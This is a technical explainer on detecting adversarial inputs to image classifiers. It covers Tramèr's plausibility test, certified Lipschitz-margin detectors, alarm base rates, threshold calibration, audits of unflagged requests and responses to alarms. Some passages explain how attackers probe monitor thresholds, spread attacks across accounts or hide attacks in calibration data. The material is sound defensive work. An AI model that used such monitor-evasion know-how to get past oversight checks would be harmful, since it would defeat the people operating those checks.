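To apply the theorem, a team needs the system's robust accuracy with detection. If a report gives only separate error rates, Tramèr's lower bound is

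$$1 - (\text{false alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{classifier's ordinary error rate})$$

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a 20% false alarm rate and a 19% miss rate for their CIFAR-10 detector against $L_2$ perturbations of up to 4. The classifier's error rate was 5%. The bound therefore implies that a slow classifier could reach 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance.

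The table gives more of Tramèr's comparisons on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the best classifiers available for the comparison, published in 2022.

| Detector's designers | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Distance at which a classifier should match it | Best classifier at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 75% at $L_2$ 2.9 | $L_2$ 1.45 | 30% |
| Feinman and colleagues | 43% at $L_2$ 2.7 | $L_2$ 1.35 | 36% |
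| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | 81% at 20/255 per pixel | 10/255 | 59% |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | 80% at 26/255 per pixel | 13/255 | 44% |
| Roth and colleagues | 66% at 8/255 per pixel | 4/255 | 79% |

The test results for 12 of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined implied a classifier better than any known at the time, though none of the detectors' designers had claimed such an advance. The tests had probably missed stronger attacks, and other researchers later broke many of these detectors.

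Classifiers have since improved, but they still fall short of the robust accuracy that the detectors' results imply. The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for pixel changes of up to 8/255 was 73.71% as of April 2026, compared with 66.56% for the best model from 2021. The Mahalanobis detector's results imply a robust accuracy of 81% at 10/255, and Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's results imply 80% at 13/255. Both figures exceed the RobustBench record even though they are for larger changes.

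The claim of 75% at an $L_2$ distance of 1.45 is harder to update because RobustBench limits $L_2$ attacks to 0.5. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) reports 84.86% at almost exactly that limit. Someone would have to test current models at 1.45 to replace the old figure of 30%.

Many of the 14 detectors were tested only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. A designer who reported only that a detector caught 95% of FGSM attacks made a narrower claim, which could be true without implying anything about classifiers. The plausibility test applies when a designer or vendor presents such a figure as protection against *any* attack of a given size.

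Passing the test is not evidence of security. Roth and colleagues' claim was modest by this standard, but their noise-based detector missed nearly all attacks that produced ordinary-looking logits.

The test can also reveal that an experiment makes no sense. Raghuram and colleagues allowed $L_2$ perturbations of up to 8.9 on MNIST, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can often turn one digit into another, so no detector could do well against the best attack.

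### The objection that the classifier is too slow

The classifier in the theorem may have to search an enormous number of possible images for each request, so a detector might be as good as its designers claim without yielding a usable classifier. If slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones, a detector's claimed results are not suspicious merely because they imply a slow classifier more robust than any fast one built so far.

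Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into that much robustness. The main shortage seems to be training data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is doing the same on new images, and more computation wouldn't obviously help with that. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks in which robust classification is possible but takes too much computation. However, people quickly recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that classifying ordinary images is not such a task.

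The objection is stronger for systems that generate text or other open-ended output. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a generative task in which a defence that computes more after seeing the input is provably stronger than any defence with a fixed model. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and a task built for the purpose, so it does not show how much extra computation would help a chatbot.

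*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes detecting adversarial inputs and correcting the model's output as equivalent for classification, where there are few possible outputs, but cites a proof that detection is strictly harder for some generative tasks. Tramèr's test is therefore a good guide for image classifiers but not for monitors of language models. The test also requires a proper distance between inputs, and the usual measure of a visible patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not provide one.

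### Detectors with a proof

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that it withstands every perturbation up to some size, so a weak test cannot inflate its results. Tramèr compared a certified classifier with a certified detector on CIFAR-10. The classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% for pixel changes of up to 4/255. By the converse theorem, a slow detector could therefore reach 39% at 8/255. The certified detector, which was fast enough to use, reached 37% at that distance. When both distances were doubled, the classifier reached 33% and the certified detector 32%.

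The figures fit the theorem's prediction that a detector can cover about twice the distance a classifier can. Tramèr is cautious about this match because extra computation can help with certification. Given enough time, a computer could check every possible image near an input.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, aim for a different guarantee. Their detector has to reject every successful attack within the limit but may also reject clean inputs. It uses the logit margin, the predicted class's lead over its closest rival, and a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how far the logits can move when the input changes:

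$$\lVert z(\hat{x}) - z(x) \rVert_2 \le L\, \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2$$

Suppose an attack of size at most $\epsilon$ changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog". On the clean image, "cat" led "dog" by at least the clean margin $\gamma(x)$. On the altered image, "dog" leads "cat" by at least $\gamma(\hat{x})$. The difference between these two logits has therefore moved by at least the sum of the margins, and the Lipschitz constant allows it to move by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$. This gives

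$$\gamma(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon - \gamma(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$$

A monitor that flags every input with a margin of at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$ will catch every successful attack within the limit. If $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.71.

This is essentially a low-confidence alarm. It works here because a small $L$ prevents a small perturbation from producing a large margin. In an ordinary network, any known bound on $L$ is so large that the monitor would flag almost every input.

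Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to a CIFAR-10 network designed to have $L = 1$. It caught every attack within the limit, as the proof requires, but at a high price:

| Largest $L_2$ perturbation covered | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% |

The smallest limit in the table is below the 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on average against their undefended CIFAR-10 classifier.

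For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate $L$ separately around each input. With these estimates, their detector caught every attack they tried on a standard CIFAR-10 network at a limit of 0.1, with a false alarm rate of about 30%. The proof covered about three-quarters of those attacks, and the detector caught the rest without any guarantee. A vendor who calls a detector certified should therefore also report the share of attacks the proof covers and the false alarm rate.

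In a test where the attacker knew about the detector, at most 2.8% of attempts on ImageNet fooled the classifier without triggering an alarm. The attacker tried to maximize the wrong class's margin but did not target the estimate of $L$, so an attack that targeted both might succeed more often.

Adversarial training makes the detector more practical because it widens the margins of clean images. On CIFAR-10, at a limit of 0.5, it reduced the false alarm rate of one version of the detector from 93.6% to 32.2%. But it also makes the classifier less accurate. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same design. The robust models' accuracy on clean images was lower by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. A team should include this loss when evaluating the monitor.

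### How many alarms are real

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 90 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary requests. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

If the false alarm rate were 0.01% and the detection rate stayed at 90%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and 47% of alarms would be real. But raising the threshold of the same monitor doesn't achieve this, because it also lowers the detection rate. The table again assumes that both kinds of score are normally distributed with the same spread.

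| False alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 46 | 100 | 31% |

Acting automatically on such alarms can do more harm than the attacks. In *Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics*, Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019) calculated this effect in a simple mathematical model of a two-class classifier with 93% accuracy. Their detector, designed for traffic in which half the inputs fool the classifier, reversed the classifier's decision whenever it raised an alarm. In ordinary traffic, this reduced accuracy to 79%. By their formulas, the detector flagged about 26% of inputs, and the classifier had been right on roughly three-quarters of those.

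They conclude that defenders should prepare for campaigns, in which attacks make up a large share of traffic, and that protecting against isolated attacks is a misguided goal. Their calculation supports this conclusion for a system that reverses decisions, but not for one that sends flagged inputs to a person, who can confirm correct decisions.

Campaigns are easier to detect if the monitor groups its alarms by account. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts with 100 requests each, and one account sends all 100 attacks. At a 1% false alarm rate, an ordinary account has one false alarm on average and about a one-in-ten-million chance of ten or more. The attacker's account has about 90 alarms. A rule that flags accounts with at least ten alarms would find the attacker and almost never flag anyone else. In practice, false alarms cluster, because a user with an unusual camera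 may trigger one with every picture. The rule also fails if the attacker spreads the attacks over 100 accounts.

### Choosing the threshold

A low share of real alarms doesn't by itself mean that the threshold is too low. Suppose reviewing an alarm costs \$1 and the reviewer recognises every attack. In the table, lowering the threshold so that the false alarm rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1% adds about 920 reviews and catches 24 more attacks, at about \$38 per extra attack caught. Lowering it further, to a rate of 1%, adds about 9,000 reviews and catches 20 more, at about \$450 each. If a successful attack costs the service \$5,000, the 1% rate is worthwhile. If it costs \$100, the team should stop at 0.1%.

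Reviewers' time may set a tighter limit. If each alarm takes one minute to review, reviewers would spend 168 hours per million requests on the monitor in the first row and about two and a half hours on the one in the last row.

Once the team has chosen a false alarm rate, it can set the threshold from recent traffic. For a rate of 0.02%, it would score 100,000 ordinary requests and set the threshold so that 20 of the scores exceed it. Because so few scores exceed the threshold, the true rate could, by chance, be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.03%.

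Attacks hidden in the sample used to set the threshold can distort it more than random variation in the sample does. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten. A team that wants a 0.01% false alarm rate would place the threshold just below the ten highest scores. If those scores belong to the attacks, the monitor will treat any request that scores slightly lower as normal. The team should therefore inspect the highest-scoring requests and remove any attacks before setting the threshold.

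### Auditing requests that raised no alarm

A small random sample of the requests that a monitor let through is unlikely to contain a rare attack. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are attacks, the chance that a sample of 1,000 includes at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

If 1 in 10,000 requests is an attack, a sample needs about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding no attacks in a sample of 1,000 shows only that attacks probably make up less than 0.3% of traffic, or fewer than 3,000 requests per million.

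Reviewing the requests that came closest to raising an alarm finds more attacks than reviewing the same number of requests at random. With the threshold in the last row of the table, the next 1,000 requests by suspicion score would include about 25 attacks, while a random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.1 on average. But this review can only find attacks with somewhat elevated suspicion scores. A confident error that the monitor can't distinguish from normal requests can be anywhere in the ranking, so a team also needs some random checks.

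The team can also insert its own attacks into the traffic and count how many raise an alarm. If the true detection rate is 90%, the rate measured with 200 test attacks would usually be within about four percentage points of it. The test also shows whether alarms reach the people who should respond. The result applies only to the kinds of attack the team inserts. The service must not act on the inserted requests.

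### What to do when an alarm goes off

The response determines how much harm an attack can do and how much the attacker learns from trying it.

| Response | Effect on a detected attack | What the attacker learns | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the request | Blocks it | That this input raised an alarm | A legitimate user gets no answer |
| Delay the answer | Slows repeated attempts | That an alarm is likely, if only flagged requests are slow | A legitimate user waits |
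| Send it to a person | Blocks it if the person recognises it | That the attack failed, and perhaps from the delay that someone checked | Staff time and some waiting |
| Log it silently | Allows it, but permits later action | Nothing at first | Storage and later review |

Rejecting flagged inputs suits decisions that can't be reversed, such as opening a door or releasing a payment. But each refusal helps an attacker learn what the monitor catches. Even if a vague error message hides the reason, the attacker can still see which inputs get an answer. Limiting attempts per account reduces how much anyone can learn this way.

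Delaying answers is most useful against an attack that uses each answer to choose its next query. An attack that needs 1,000 answers in sequence would take less than two minutes if each took a tenth of a second, but about 17 hours if each took a minute. If the service delays only flagged requests, the attacker can tell from the wait which requests were flagged. Delaying a random selection of ordinary requests as well makes this signal less reliable, but more users have to wait.

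A human reviewer can often correct the error as well as stop the attack, because the altered panda image still looks like a panda to a person. Malware is harder to check, since the reviewer may need to run the file or take it apart.

Silent logging reveals the least to an attacker and suits decisions that the service can undo, such as recommending a product or publishing a post that moderators can remove later. It stays secret only while the service's behaviour doesn't change. If an account loses access seconds after a request, its owner can guess which request caused it. Blocking many accounts at once, some days later, makes that guess harder but gives the attacker more time.

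Zhang and colleagues suggest human review for content moderation, a second identity check for face or voice recognition, and a safe stop for a self-driving car. The first two are practical if alarms are rare enough, but the safe stop is much harder to justify. Their best false alarm rate on ImageNet was 3.6%, which would cause about one false alarm every second in a camera taking 30 pictures a second. Their detectors also took between 0.19 and 0.42 seconds per ImageNet picture, while Zhang and colleagues say a car has only tens of milliseconds. An attacker who only wants to stop the car would just need to set off the alarm. A car would need to combine evidence from several frames or sensors before reacting, and slowing down may be a better first response than stopping.

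A service can use two thresholds, logging every request above the low one for later review and rejecting only those above the high one. The attacker then learns where the high threshold is but not the low one, and attempts that stay just below the high threshold are still logged.
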